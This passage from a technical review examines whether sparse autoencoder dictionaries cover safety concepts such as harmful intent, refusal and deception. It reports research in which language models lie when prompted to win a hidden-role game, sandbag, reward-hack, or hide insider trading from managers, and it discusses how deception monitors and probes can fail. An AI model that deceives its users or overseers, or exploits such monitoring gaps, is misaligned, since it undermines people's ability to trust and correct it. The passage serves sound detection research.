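Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the study because he expects that even a dictionary that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not give sparse probes that transfer much better than ordinary ones. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse result, but that a large gap implies a failure to find the right concepts, whatever the cause. Marks's objection answers the results on unfamiliar data well, but it doesn't explain why single entries failed on the training examples, where transfer was not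 an issue.

Another participant in the thread suggested that the dictionary might contain the model's own version of harmful intent, which agrees with the benchmark's version in most but not all cases. He proposed testing whether entries predict what the model does, such as refusing, instead of whether they match a person's label. A coverage survey could use both tests. If an entry predicts refusals well but matches human labels badly, the list of concepts may need changing rather than the dictionary.

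### The same comparison on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked beyond harmful intent and tested probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They read the activation at the last token of each text, again at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and compared them with five standard types of classifier trained on the full activation.

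Trying many dictionary probes and keeping the best test score makes it easy to find one that beats ordinary probes. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation data to choose a method for each task, then compared the test scores with and without dictionary probes among the options. When training data were plentiful and balanced, they selected a dictionary probe on 14 tasks, and including dictionary probes slightly lowered the average score. Dictionary probes also gave no consistent advantage with few examples, with one class much rarer than the other, or with partly wrong labels. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as translated text, ordinary probes generally transferred better.

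Overall, dictionary probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. On a sample of 60 tasks, using each entry's highest activation anywhere in the text raised the figure to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines included a probe that could also use the whole text. A higher L0 improved the dictionary probes, and dictionary width made little difference.

An entry can count as coverage even if it performs slightly worse than a probe, though, so the paper's examination of individual entries is more informative about coverage than the win rates. For each task, the researchers found the best single entry in a dictionary of about 131,000 and had a language model label it.

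| Task | AUROC of the best entry | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "living room" | 0.999 | Rooms in a house, particularly living rooms |
| Places in Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Three different news topics | 0.988–0.991 | Mathematical or programming notation |
| Headlines from the Obama years | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |

A survey that accepted any entry above 0.95 would count the first three rows as five covered concepts. Only the living-room entry has a fitting label. The Italian entry seems to respond to Italian things, but its label is wrong. The three news topics share the same best entry, which, according to Kantamneni and colleagues, separates the classes by text length, so it is not a clean entry for any of them.

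Even the living-room entry is less general than its label. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC dropped from 0.99 to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the entry responded most strongly to English and did not fire on the French at all. It should therefore count as a clean entry for the English phrase "living room", but not for living rooms in general. Harmful requests also come in many languages, so a survey that tests only English could miss similar gaps.

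The labels used to test an entry can also be wrong. An entry in a million-entry dictionary responded to ungrammatical sentences but had an AUROC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a grammar dataset. Many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labels as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." On 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Where they differed, the entry was right considerably more often than a probe trained on the original labels. The probe had learned some of the dataset's errors, which the entry avoided because it was learned without labels.

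In his audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin found that a test based on the 113 tasks was the most reliable measure he examined. For a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 65,000 entries, average accuracy was 0.763 using one entry and 0.800 using five. Rerunning the test with new random seeds changed these scores by a few thousandths, so the difference between them is real. The test was still poor at ranking variants of a single design. The 0.763 average also doesn't show how many of the tasks have a good entry.

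Newer designs have made little difference. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released over about 14 months and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a new design that clearly beat its competitors on SAEBench's five probing datasets but only marginally on the larger set of 113, so judging progress by the five alone would have been too optimistic.

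In a discussion of Kantamneni and Engels's post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a reader argued that even an ideal dictionary could do worse than ordinary probes in this comparison, because the model may represent a task's concept at some other layer, or not linearly at any layer. For instance, a model probably doesn't compute whether the end of a text follows logically from the beginning unless something prompts it to. A probe on the full activation can still score fairly well by combining many weak clues, which a probe limited to a few dictionary entries cannot do. One respondent agreed that using a single layer somewhat favours ordinary probes, but doubted that the effect was large. A coverage survey avoids much of this problem by counting only concepts that a probe detects, provided it probes each one at its best layer. It can still include concepts that the model builds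 from many parts.

The same pattern appears in a physics model. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single dictionary entry passed the tests for that property.

### Probes for deception

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, made the comparison for deception. Smith and colleagues report that its linear probes also outperformed probes built on SAE entries.

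The difference nearly disappears when the probe can use the whole dictionary. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, using either activations from one layer of Gemma 2 27B or all 131,072 entries of a dictionary for that layer. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. They estimated a ceiling by training probes on half of each test set and testing them on the other half, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive.

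| Kind of lie | Transfer: activations | Transfer: entries | Ceiling: activations | Ceiling: entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

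The scores are AUROCs, and the transfer columns use logistic regression. The entries preserve nearly everything these probes can use, so the reconstruction error probably doesn't contain a strong linear signal for deception. The result doesn't show whether one entry, or even ten, would be enough.

The probes on full activations transfer badly, which is the more awkward finding. A score of 0.35 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Such a probe cannot confirm that the model has a general concept of deception, so it doesn't justify counting "the model is deceiving its user" as a single item in the denominator.

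However, a probe can transfer poorly even when the general concept is present. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-play scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading scenarios and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on each test scenario reached 0.87 to 0.95. When Yoo and Skapars limited the role-play probe to about 8 to 15 principal components of the training activations, chosen using labels from the test scenario, it nearly matched the probes trained on the test scenarios. The role-play data therefore contained a direction that carries over, but an ordinary probe mixed it with surface features of role-play.

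This is a problem for any method that looks for an entry by comparing its direction with a probe's. An entry that represented deception well could have a low similarity to a probe that relied heavily on role-play mannerisms, and an entry for role-play could look like a good match. Scoring entries on labelled lies from several unrelated scenarios is safer. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a related weakness in which, because of superposition, a boundary that looks linear for the combinations of concepts in the training data can stop being linear for new combinations.

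Checking which ordinary text a probe responds to can also show whether it has found a general concept. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this with a probe that distinguished AI-written from human text, it responded mainly to punctuation. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a more encouraging example. It derives a direction for reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task) from simple synthetic code examples. On web text, the direction responded strongly to a passage about computers designed to do well only on speed tests, and to one about an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information for itself. Neither passage resembles the training examples, so this direction would be a better standard for a dictionary entry than a probe that has only a high score on its own dataset.

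### What the reconstruction leaves out

The probes on reconstructed activations show how much a dictionary loses about one concept. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) instead examines the whole reconstruction error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, in dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and measures how much of it a linear function of the activation can predict.

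The reason for asking is that a missing concept should leave a simple trace. Suppose a dictionary lacks a concept whose direction $\mathbf{a}$ has length 1 and is at right angles to everything else in the activation. The error is then

$$\mathbf{e} = (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{a},$$

which is exactly linear in $\mathbf{x}$. Errors that depend on which entries happen to cross their firing thresholds are not linear in this way.

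A linear function of the activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary. Predicting only the error's size was easier, at 70–95% of the variance. Shrinkage could explain some of the linearly predictable error, since the reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted error pointed in a substantially different direction from the activation.

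Engels and colleagues call the unpredictable remainder nonlinear error. As the dictionaries grew wider at a fixed L0, this error stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance in the middle layers and fell a little in some other layers. Nearly all the benefit of extra width in the middle layers therefore came from reducing the linear part of the error. Since wider dictionaries learn additional concepts, the concepts still missing should be mostly in the linear part. But missing concepts don't account for all of the linear part, because some of it remained when the researchers extrapolated the trend to much wider dictionaries.

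They checked this by training new SAEs on each part of the error. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part, and the entries learned from the linear part were about five percentage points more interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small, so the nonlinear part may well contain some learnable concepts. A slower, more thorough method of choosing which entries fire reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so better encoding alone is unlikely to remove that part.

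Narrow and wide dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same passages badly. Multiplying a narrow dictionary's error on each token by a single constant predicted a wider dictionary's errors well. Text that one dictionary reconstructs badly is therefore a sensible place to look for concepts that the whole family lacks.

The total error is almost useless as evidence about a particular rare concept. Engels and colleagues used about 247,000 tokens, and a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens would have about a 2.5% chance of appearing in a sample that size. Even in a sample large enough to contain it, if the concept made up 5% of the variance on its own tokens, it would contribute five billionths of the total variance, so adding a perfect entry for it would not visibly change the error.

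A safety team could make the error more informative by measuring it on labelled examples, along the direction of a probe that transfers well. For a probe direction $\mathbf{w}$, the difference between the average lie and the average honest answer splits into two parts:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{e},$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the difference between the two averages. If the error term supplied 40% of the total, the dictionary would be leaving out 40% of the signal that the probe uses. If it supplied almost none, the team would know to look for the concept among combinations of existing entries.

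### The argument from discovery

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that critics have tested dictionaries for the wrong purpose. The disappointing results all come from trying to detect, steer or remove concepts that researchers named in advance. These include the results on the 113 tasks and another large comparison, by Wu and colleagues, in which four methods, including asking a language model, detected 500 concepts better than SAE entries did. The successes come from cases where researchers don't know which concept they are looking for.

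In one of their examples, researchers trained an SAE on vectors representing news headlines, picked the entries that best predicted how many readers clicked, and turned the entries' labels into hypotheses. Another example comes from a study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets. An entry for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and the line ended with "rabbit". A probe could have detected this plan only if someone had thought to train one for "rabbit".

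Peng, Movva and colleagues add that unreliable entries can still be useful for discovery. Once an entry has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the entry. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a topic appears in 10% of headlines and raises the click rate by 10 percentage points, and an entry fires on only a fifth of those headlines (20% recall) and on nothing else. The headlines on which it fires will have a click rate about 9.2 points higher than the rest, which is nearly the full effect, measured from a fifth as many examples.

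This is a good answer to worries about holes, and it means that coverage for discovery can be higher than coverage for monitoring. But it doesn't address missing entries. Researchers can correct a bad suggestion by checking it, but they get no suggestion for a concept that has no entry. Suppose a model has 20 habits that its developers would want to know about, and its dictionary has at least a rough entry for 12. An audit based on the entries might find all 12 without revealing that eight more exist. Missing entries can also mislead researchers. Without the entry for "rabbit", the researchers might have seen only a general entry for words with the right rhyme and concluded that the model had not yet chosen a word.

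Discovering unknown concepts is also only part of safety work. Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important, and a monitor for sabotage or deception has to detect a concept its builders have already named. Where labelled examples exist, the harmful-intent study suggests using a probe, which makes the lack of a clean dictionary entry matter less.

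Marks points to a harder case, in which people can name the concept but can't collect data that isolates it. His example is a model that tells people what it thinks is correct and a model that tells them what they already believe. If the two give the same answers on every example that people can check, no labels separate them, so nobody can train a probe for the difference. A dictionary entry might still reveal it. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this, and attributes only about 35% of it to unexpected discoveries. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. If they are common, dictionaries would be most useful for the concepts whose coverage nobody can check with a probe.

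## Training-data experiments on refusal and rare safety concepts

A probe can show that a dictionary lacks an entry for a concept, but seldom why. The most direct way to find out is to train a second dictionary on different text while keeping the model, layer, width and sparsity penalty the same. If the second dictionary has the entry, the model did represent the concept, and the first dictionary probably missed it because of its training text. Such a gap is systematic, so someone who knew the text could have predicted it, and retraining on the same text with a new random seed would not reliably fill it.

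Unlike the survey of chemical elements, this kind of experiment can also separate the effect of a concept's rarity in the dictionary's training text from the effect of its rarity in the model's. The model stays fixed, so only the dictionary's text can explain a difference between dictionaries.

Refusal is the best-studied case. Requests that a chat model should decline are common in chat logs but rare on the web, and researchers can compare dictionary entries with a known refusal direction.

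### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that adding a single direction to a chat model's activations makes it refuse even harmless requests. The direction is the difference between two averages, taken at the end of the prompt:

$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Passing the same prompts through a dictionary gives a rebuilt version,

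$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_i \left(\bar f_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right)\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the average activation of entry $i$ on each set of prompts. The decoder's constant term cancels. If the dictionary had one clean entry for refusal and the two sets of prompts differed in nothing else, a single term would supply nearly the whole sum.

The prompts differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model decides to refuse it. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found separate sets of entries for harm and refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the harm entries influencing the refusal entries. Even a perfect dictionary might therefore need at least two entries to rebuild this direction.

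### Web text against chat data

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two dictionaries on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Each had 32,768 entries and was trained on 400 million tokens. The training text for one came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and for the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers put the Pile passages into the model's chat format, so the training data for both dictionaries included the markers around a user's turn.

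| Training text | Variance explained on chat data | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat data | 81% | 74% |
| The Pile | 75% | 81% |

Each dictionary lost only six or seven percentage points on the other's text, but the difference for refusal was much larger. When the researchers kept only the most important entries and refitted their weights, it took more than 32 entries from the web-text dictionary to rebuild the refusal direction better than a single entry from the chat dictionary did.

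The two dictionaries also learned different kinds of entries. Of the three entries that contributed most in the chat dictionary, two fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the third fired at the end of harmless requests. In the web-text dictionary, one of the top three often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and another fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text entry closest to the refusal direction fired on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it represented harm as a topic rather than the moment before the model declines.

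The amount of text doesn't explain the result, because a dictionary trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also beat the web-text dictionary on this and many of the other measures. The kind of text also mattered more than the version of the model. Kissane and colleagues used chat data to train a dictionary on the base model, the version before chat training, and it reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the web-text dictionary trained on the chat model. One explanation is that chat training creates few new directions and mostly changes when the model uses existing ones.

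The main weakness is that Kissane and colleagues trained only one dictionary for each combination of model and text. Paulo and Belrose found that many entries change with the random seed alone, so finding one good refusal entry could be partly luck. Luck is less likely to explain a gap that persists across 32 entries. Kissane and colleagues also left open whether a wider web-text dictionary would match the chat dictionary. They did not measure any entry's precision or recall, so the chat dictionary's best entry may not track refusal cleanly.

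### How many entries carry refusal

Counts in later studies range from one to 20 entries, but much of the variation comes from the researchers' methods. Yeo and colleagues kept the 20 most influential entries across all layers for each of seven categories of harm, choosing that number after testing several settings. Seven of the 20 appeared in every category for Gemma, and ten for Llama. These shared entries related more to refusal itself, while the others seemed to represent particular harms such as violence or drugs.

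*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 categories of refusal. Some involve harm, such as hate speech and crime. Others don't, such as incomplete questions, tasks the model can't perform, and requests that treat the model as a person. Each category had its own direction in Gemma 2 9B, and pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6.

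The researchers ranked entries by how much more often they fired before correct refusals than before correct answers, and took the top ten for each category. A small core of entries recurred across the categories, and the rest were specific to one or a few, such as entries for legal disclaimers or for terse replies like "I don't understand." A coverage list with a single "refusal" item would therefore miss most of this structure, while a list with 11 items would count the same core entries many times.

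Combining each category's refusal entries produced a direction similar to the category's own, with an average cosine of 0.85 to 0.97. This looks much better than Kissane and colleagues' web-text result, although the Gemma dictionaries were also trained on ordinary text in a chat format. The much larger model may have helped. The measure is also less strict, since a cosine of 0.90 leaves 19% of the direction's squared length unexplained.

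Labels were less reliable. Joad and colleagues had a language model describe the entries, and several of the shared ones got a label about harm when the examples came from one dataset and a label about the model's abilities when they came from another. A search by label could therefore find or miss such an entry depending on the examples used for labelling.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that a refusal entry may represent the manner of a reply. The refusal direction in its chat model broke down into seven entries, all of this kind. The entry that best separated refusals from wrong answers represented a kind of hedge that the paper calls a "moment hedge". Another produced the first word of the standard refusal, and it was the only entry whose effect on the model the researchers tested. Their dictionary came from the base model and explained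 only half of the variance in the activations studied, so a better dictionary might divide the direction differently.

### What steering adds to the evidence

Researchers often confirm a refusal entry by raising it and counting refusals. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the entries that fired while Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refused a single dangerous request. Fewer than 100 fired on at least two tokens of the refusal, and raising any of five of them made the model refuse more. The researchers then held the most effective one at a fixed high value:

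| Value of the entry | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model scored lower because it got more questions wrong, not because it refused to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers, and on the multiple-choice test it chose option C far more often than any other. Performance fell as much or more when they instead raised an entry for Western philosophy, so the damage seems to come from forcing any entry to a high value. The lower scores are therefore little evidence of whether the refusal entry mixes in other concepts.

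The extra refusals of safe prompts are weak evidence too. Steering applies the same change to every prompt, so even an entry that normally fired only before justified refusals would make the model refuse harmless requests. Joad and colleagues found that steering Gemma with refusal entries raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together in all 11 categories. Gemma handled half of the test prompts correctly before steering, and its overall accuracy stayed between 50% and 56% with steering.

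He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a dictionary trained on web text can still contain an entry that produces refusals. They trained dictionaries for the Qwen3 chat models on educational web pages. Amplifying one entry in the dictionary for the 4-billion-parameter model increased refusals of unsafe prompts in a standard test from 69% to 95%, and of safe ones from 3% to 52%. Replies counted as refusals if they contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so an entry that only makes the model apologise could also raise these rates.

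An entry can work for steering even if a monitor couldn't use it. Steering only requires a direction that affects the output, but a monitor needs an entry that fires when the model is about to refuse and at no other time. None of these steering experiments measured whether the entries fire that selectively.

### Three ways to adapt a dictionary to a domain

Chat logs are plentiful, so training a new dictionary on them is easy. For a narrower subject, a team may have only a few million tokens. The team can continue training a general dictionary on those tokens, train a small new dictionary on them alone, or train a small dictionary to reconstruct only what the general one misses. An experiment on Gemma 2B compared all three methods on school and college textbooks, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject.

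| Method | Recovery of the model's predictions | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the general dictionary | Slightly better | Almost identical to the old ones |
| Train a small dictionary directly | Slightly better | More common on the web, less specific to the subject |
| Train on the general dictionary's errors | Slightly worse | Rarer on the web, newer and more specific |

The first row shows that judging a dictionary by its reconstructions can be misleading. Fine-tuning improved the reconstructions by shifting all the entries slightly towards the subject. The passages that activated each entry most strongly stayed the same, so the entries' interpretations did too, and the dictionary gained essentially no new concepts. In blind ratings of 100 entries per dictionary for mathematics, the dictionary trained on errors scored higher for specificity than the direct one, and the result for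 biology was similar. The best entries learned from errors included ones for the base case of a proof by induction and for natural selection changing how common a trait is.

In work it presented as preliminary, Anthropic tried a fourth method, adding text on a subject to the ordinary training mixture. According to Kissane and colleagues, adding synthetic text related to biological weapons produced more entries on that subject, and classifiers built on the resulting dictionary improved. The new entries were also more detailed, which may mean that the added text split existing concepts further. One respondent to the Kissane post guessed that a very narrow training set would cause an inconvenient amount of splitting, because a dictionary with few concepts to learn would use its spare entries for niche combinations.

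Mixing can also make a dictionary of fixed width lose general concepts, especially those that were only just frequent enough to have an entry. Suppose a dictionary has 131,000 alive entries. By the frequency pattern from the Claude dictionaries, a concept then needs to occur about once in 131,000 tokens to have even odds of an entry. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens of web text has almost no chance. If it occurs once in 10,000 tokens of safety text, an equal mixture of the two raises its frequency to about one in 20,000, well above the threshold. But a general concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens of web text and never in the safety text falls to once in 200,000, below the threshold.

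### Finding the text and weighting the rare cases

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started from an even smaller sample and used it to search for more text. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens from research papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related web text, then fine-tuned a general dictionary for Gemma 2B on that text. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by shared words, especially when they tested the dictionary on physics text in a different format. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the other format, probably because the dictionary was learning the papers' layout.

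To measure the effect on rare concepts, the researchers listed the ten tokens that each entry's direction promotes most strongly, then counted the share of tokens in physics papers that appeared on at least one list. The specialised dictionary covered a much larger share of rare tokens than one fine-tuned on general web text. This is only indirect evidence of coverage, since an entry can promote a word without detecting the concept behind it.

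Even within a subject, ordinary training favours the common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore replaced the average loss over a batch of $N$ examples with a tilted loss,

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\mathcal{L}_i}\right),$$

which approaches the average as $t$ approaches zero and the largest single loss as $t$ grows. Suppose that 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 5. The average is 1.04, so the rare example hardly matters. With $t=10$ the tilted loss is about 4.54, and nearly all of it comes from that example.

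In a small test model, tilting reduced the worst errors on rare tokens and slightly increased the average error. It also produced entries that fire more broadly, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as trading precision for higher recall. The loss of precision might be too great for a monitor for rare misconduct, where most alarms may already be false. The method also gives weight to whatever the dictionary reconstructs worst, which could be garbled text as easily as a safety concept.

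Their practical test used a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. In its training data, every professor was male and every nurse was female, so it relied on gender. The researchers removed the dictionary entries that contributed most to this reliance. They then measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession, such as male nurses, had the lowest accuracy.

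| Dictionaries | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of the width | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, starting from the cut version | 78.8% | 88.5% |

At full width, the advantage of specialised dictionaries almost disappeared once the researchers retrained the classifier. Gender is also a common concept, so this part of the test has little bearing on rare ones. The cut dictionaries are more informative because they had gaps. Fine-tuning on 8 million tokens, retrieved with only five example biographies, repaired most of the damage without adding width. Evidently, more suitable text can make up for a shortage of entries when the task is narrow enough.

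### The safety-adapted dictionary

The largest experiment on safety text comes from Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They continued training a public dictionary of 131,072 entries for Llama 3.1 8B on 654 million tokens, half general web text and half safety text from 51 public sources. The safety text contained harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that models often refuse, and safety dialogues.

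On safety text held out from training, the variance explained rose from 73.0% to 84.3% at a similar L0, so the unexplained part shrank by about 42%. On general text it barely changed, from 75.6% to 76.0%. The general text is a rough control, since longer training alone should have improved both. This result is better than what Kissane and colleagues got by replacing web text entirely with chat data, but an average over general text wouldn't reveal the loss of a few rare dictionary entries.

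Li and colleagues also counted safety entries. On TRIDENT-Edge, a pool of harmful prompts, the count rose 8%, from 54,390 in the original dictionary to 58,729 in the adapted one. On a second pool, of harmless prompts that look harmful, it rose 11%.

These counts are much too large to be counts of safety concepts, since they include more than 40% of each dictionary. The reason is the definition. If entry $j$ fires on a share $p_j$ of prompts, its score is

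$$\text{score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j^{\text{safety}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safety}}} - \log\frac{p_j^{\text{general}}}{1-p_j^{\text{general}}},$$

apart from a small constant that avoids division by zero, and any entry with a score above zero counts. An entry that fires on 2.1% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of ordinary instructions therefore qualifies. An entry unrelated to safety could land on either side of zero by chance or because of differences in style. Even among the 50 highest-scoring entries in the original dictionary, Li and colleagues judged ten to be generic, including one for pedicures and beauty treatments.

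They also used a language model to pick out safety-related entries based on their labels, which yielded 7,509 of the original 54,390 (13.8%). Like the total that Weng and colleagues reported, this is a count of entries and doesn't show how many concepts the entries cover.

The increase of 4,339 is equally hard to interpret. The adapted dictionary's safety set has 11,776 index numbers that were not in the original set, so about 7,400 of the original ones are no longer included. But training changed the directions considerably (their average cosine similarity to their starting points was 0.73), so an entry with the same index number may now represent something else. The new training text also included TRIDENT prompts, which may have raised the count on that pool.

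The examples of new entries are more convincing than the totals. They include one for the "layering" stage of money laundering, one for paying earlier investors with new investors' money, and several for jailbreak templates, such as instructions to adopt an unrestricted persona. All of these entries describe the content of prompts.

Li and colleagues used the dictionaries to choose safety training data for other models, and using the adapted dictionary instead of the original made little overall difference. The combined score for safety and usefulness rose from 87.1 to 88.0 on one model and fell from 82.3 to 79.4 on another. Both models better resisted one set of jailbreak prompts, but the second also refused more harmless requests. The adapted dictionary reconstructed safety text better and had thousands more safety entries, but these gains did not reliably lead to better results.

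### How much of a gap better data can close

No study has checked a fixed list of safety concepts for clean entries before and after a change of training text, so the available figures are indirect. Training on chat data closed about half of the gap between dictionary entries and a full probe for harmful intent. It also reduced the number of entries needed to mostly reconstruct a refusal direction from dozens to a few. Training on safety text removed about two fifths of the unexplained variance. For concepts that appear often in text a team can collect, it is reasonable to expect more suitable data to close around half of the gap, and sometimes more. A direct test would train dictionaries with several random seeds on each kind of text and score every concept on passages that none of the dictionaries has seen.

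Training data is harder to supply for concepts about the model's own conduct, because the text has to make the model represent the concept, and reading another model's lie may not make it represent itself as lying. LmSys-Chat-1M contains replies from many models, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that replies written by the model under study might work better for some concepts. Such replies are easy to collect for refusal, because harmful requests reliably produce refusals. A team that wanted a dictionary entry for sabotage would need a model that commits sabotage often enough to fill a training set, or would have to prompt a model to act it out, which might not produce the same representation.

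Targeted data also requires someone to name the concept in advance. This limits its value for discovering unknown concepts, which is the strongest reason to use dictionaries. A team can collect text about money laundering because it already knows to worry about it. Training on a dictionary's errors requires less prior knowledge because the team only has to choose a broad subject, and the SAE can find the missing concepts within it.

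## Elicited lying as a test of deception entries

Ordinary training text contains few of a model's own lies, but researchers can elicit them by giving the model a reason to lie. They can then check whether the entries labelled for deception fire during the lie. Before these tests, the main evidence for deception entries came from the text that makes them fire and from a few steering trials.

### The deception entries in Claude 3 Sonnet

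In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues list ten entries from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries under "deception and social manipulation". Some labels describe people tricking others, lying about what they have done, or getting close to someone for an ulterior motive. Two labels, one about expressing an opinion and one about empathy, fit the category poorly. The main text highlights entries for secrecy, treacherous turns, biding time, and influence and manipulation. The influence and manipulation entry activates on tips for getting back on a boss's good side.

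To find entries for concepts such as deception, Templeton and colleagues wrote prompts about a concept, or had Claude write them, and looked for entries that fired on these prompts but not on contrasting ones. This method lists the concepts they found but not the ones they looked for and missed. A list of ten kinds of deception would mean 83% coverage if they had looked for 12, but 5% if they had looked for 200. They don't claim that the list is complete. They have no estimate of how many features the model contains, think they have probably missed most of them, and caution that their work doesn't show that any entry is useful for safety.

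The steering trials with the secrecy and internal-conflict entries show that some entries affect whether Claude lies. But in the trial with the forgotten word, raising an entry for openness and honesty also made Claude admit the truth. So if steering an entry corrects a lie, that is weak evidence that the entry represents lying.

### The Secret Agenda game

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested deception entries on actual lies. They adapted the board game Secret Hitler, in which players with hidden roles elect a leader. The model receives a prewritten transcript of five rounds and joins in the sixth as the Fascist Leader, who wins by becoming president. Two players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon offenders. The prompt begins with an instruction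 to play ruthlessly to win.

All 38 models that the researchers tested lied at least once. Claude Opus 4, for instance, promised to answer "directly and honestly" and then falsely claimed to be a Liberal. All six models that played a version with snails and slugs, which removes the political content, also lied at least once. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted its role in a version with teams called Truthers and Liars, and Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials.

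Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so the individual rates are imprecise. Two lies in ten trials, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. The researchers call their findings preliminary and acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about spontaneous lying, because the models were instructed to win at all costs. This matters less for testing a dictionary, which only requires clear lies.

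The test on Gemma 2 used entries from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000, found by searching the labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Entries labelled for deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in news contexts did not activate during most of the lies. Only an entry for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

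Of the entries that did not activate, the one for falsehoods in political speech is the most surprising, since a candidate's false speech seems to fit that label exactly. The secrecy entry is harder to interpret because every player in the game has a secret role. It might activate just as reliably on an honest speech, and DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also ran the entries on transcripts from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 concealed insider trading from its managers. Gemma was reading another model's lie in those transcripts, so an entry that tracks Gemma's own lying should not have activated.

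### Steering more than 100 entries

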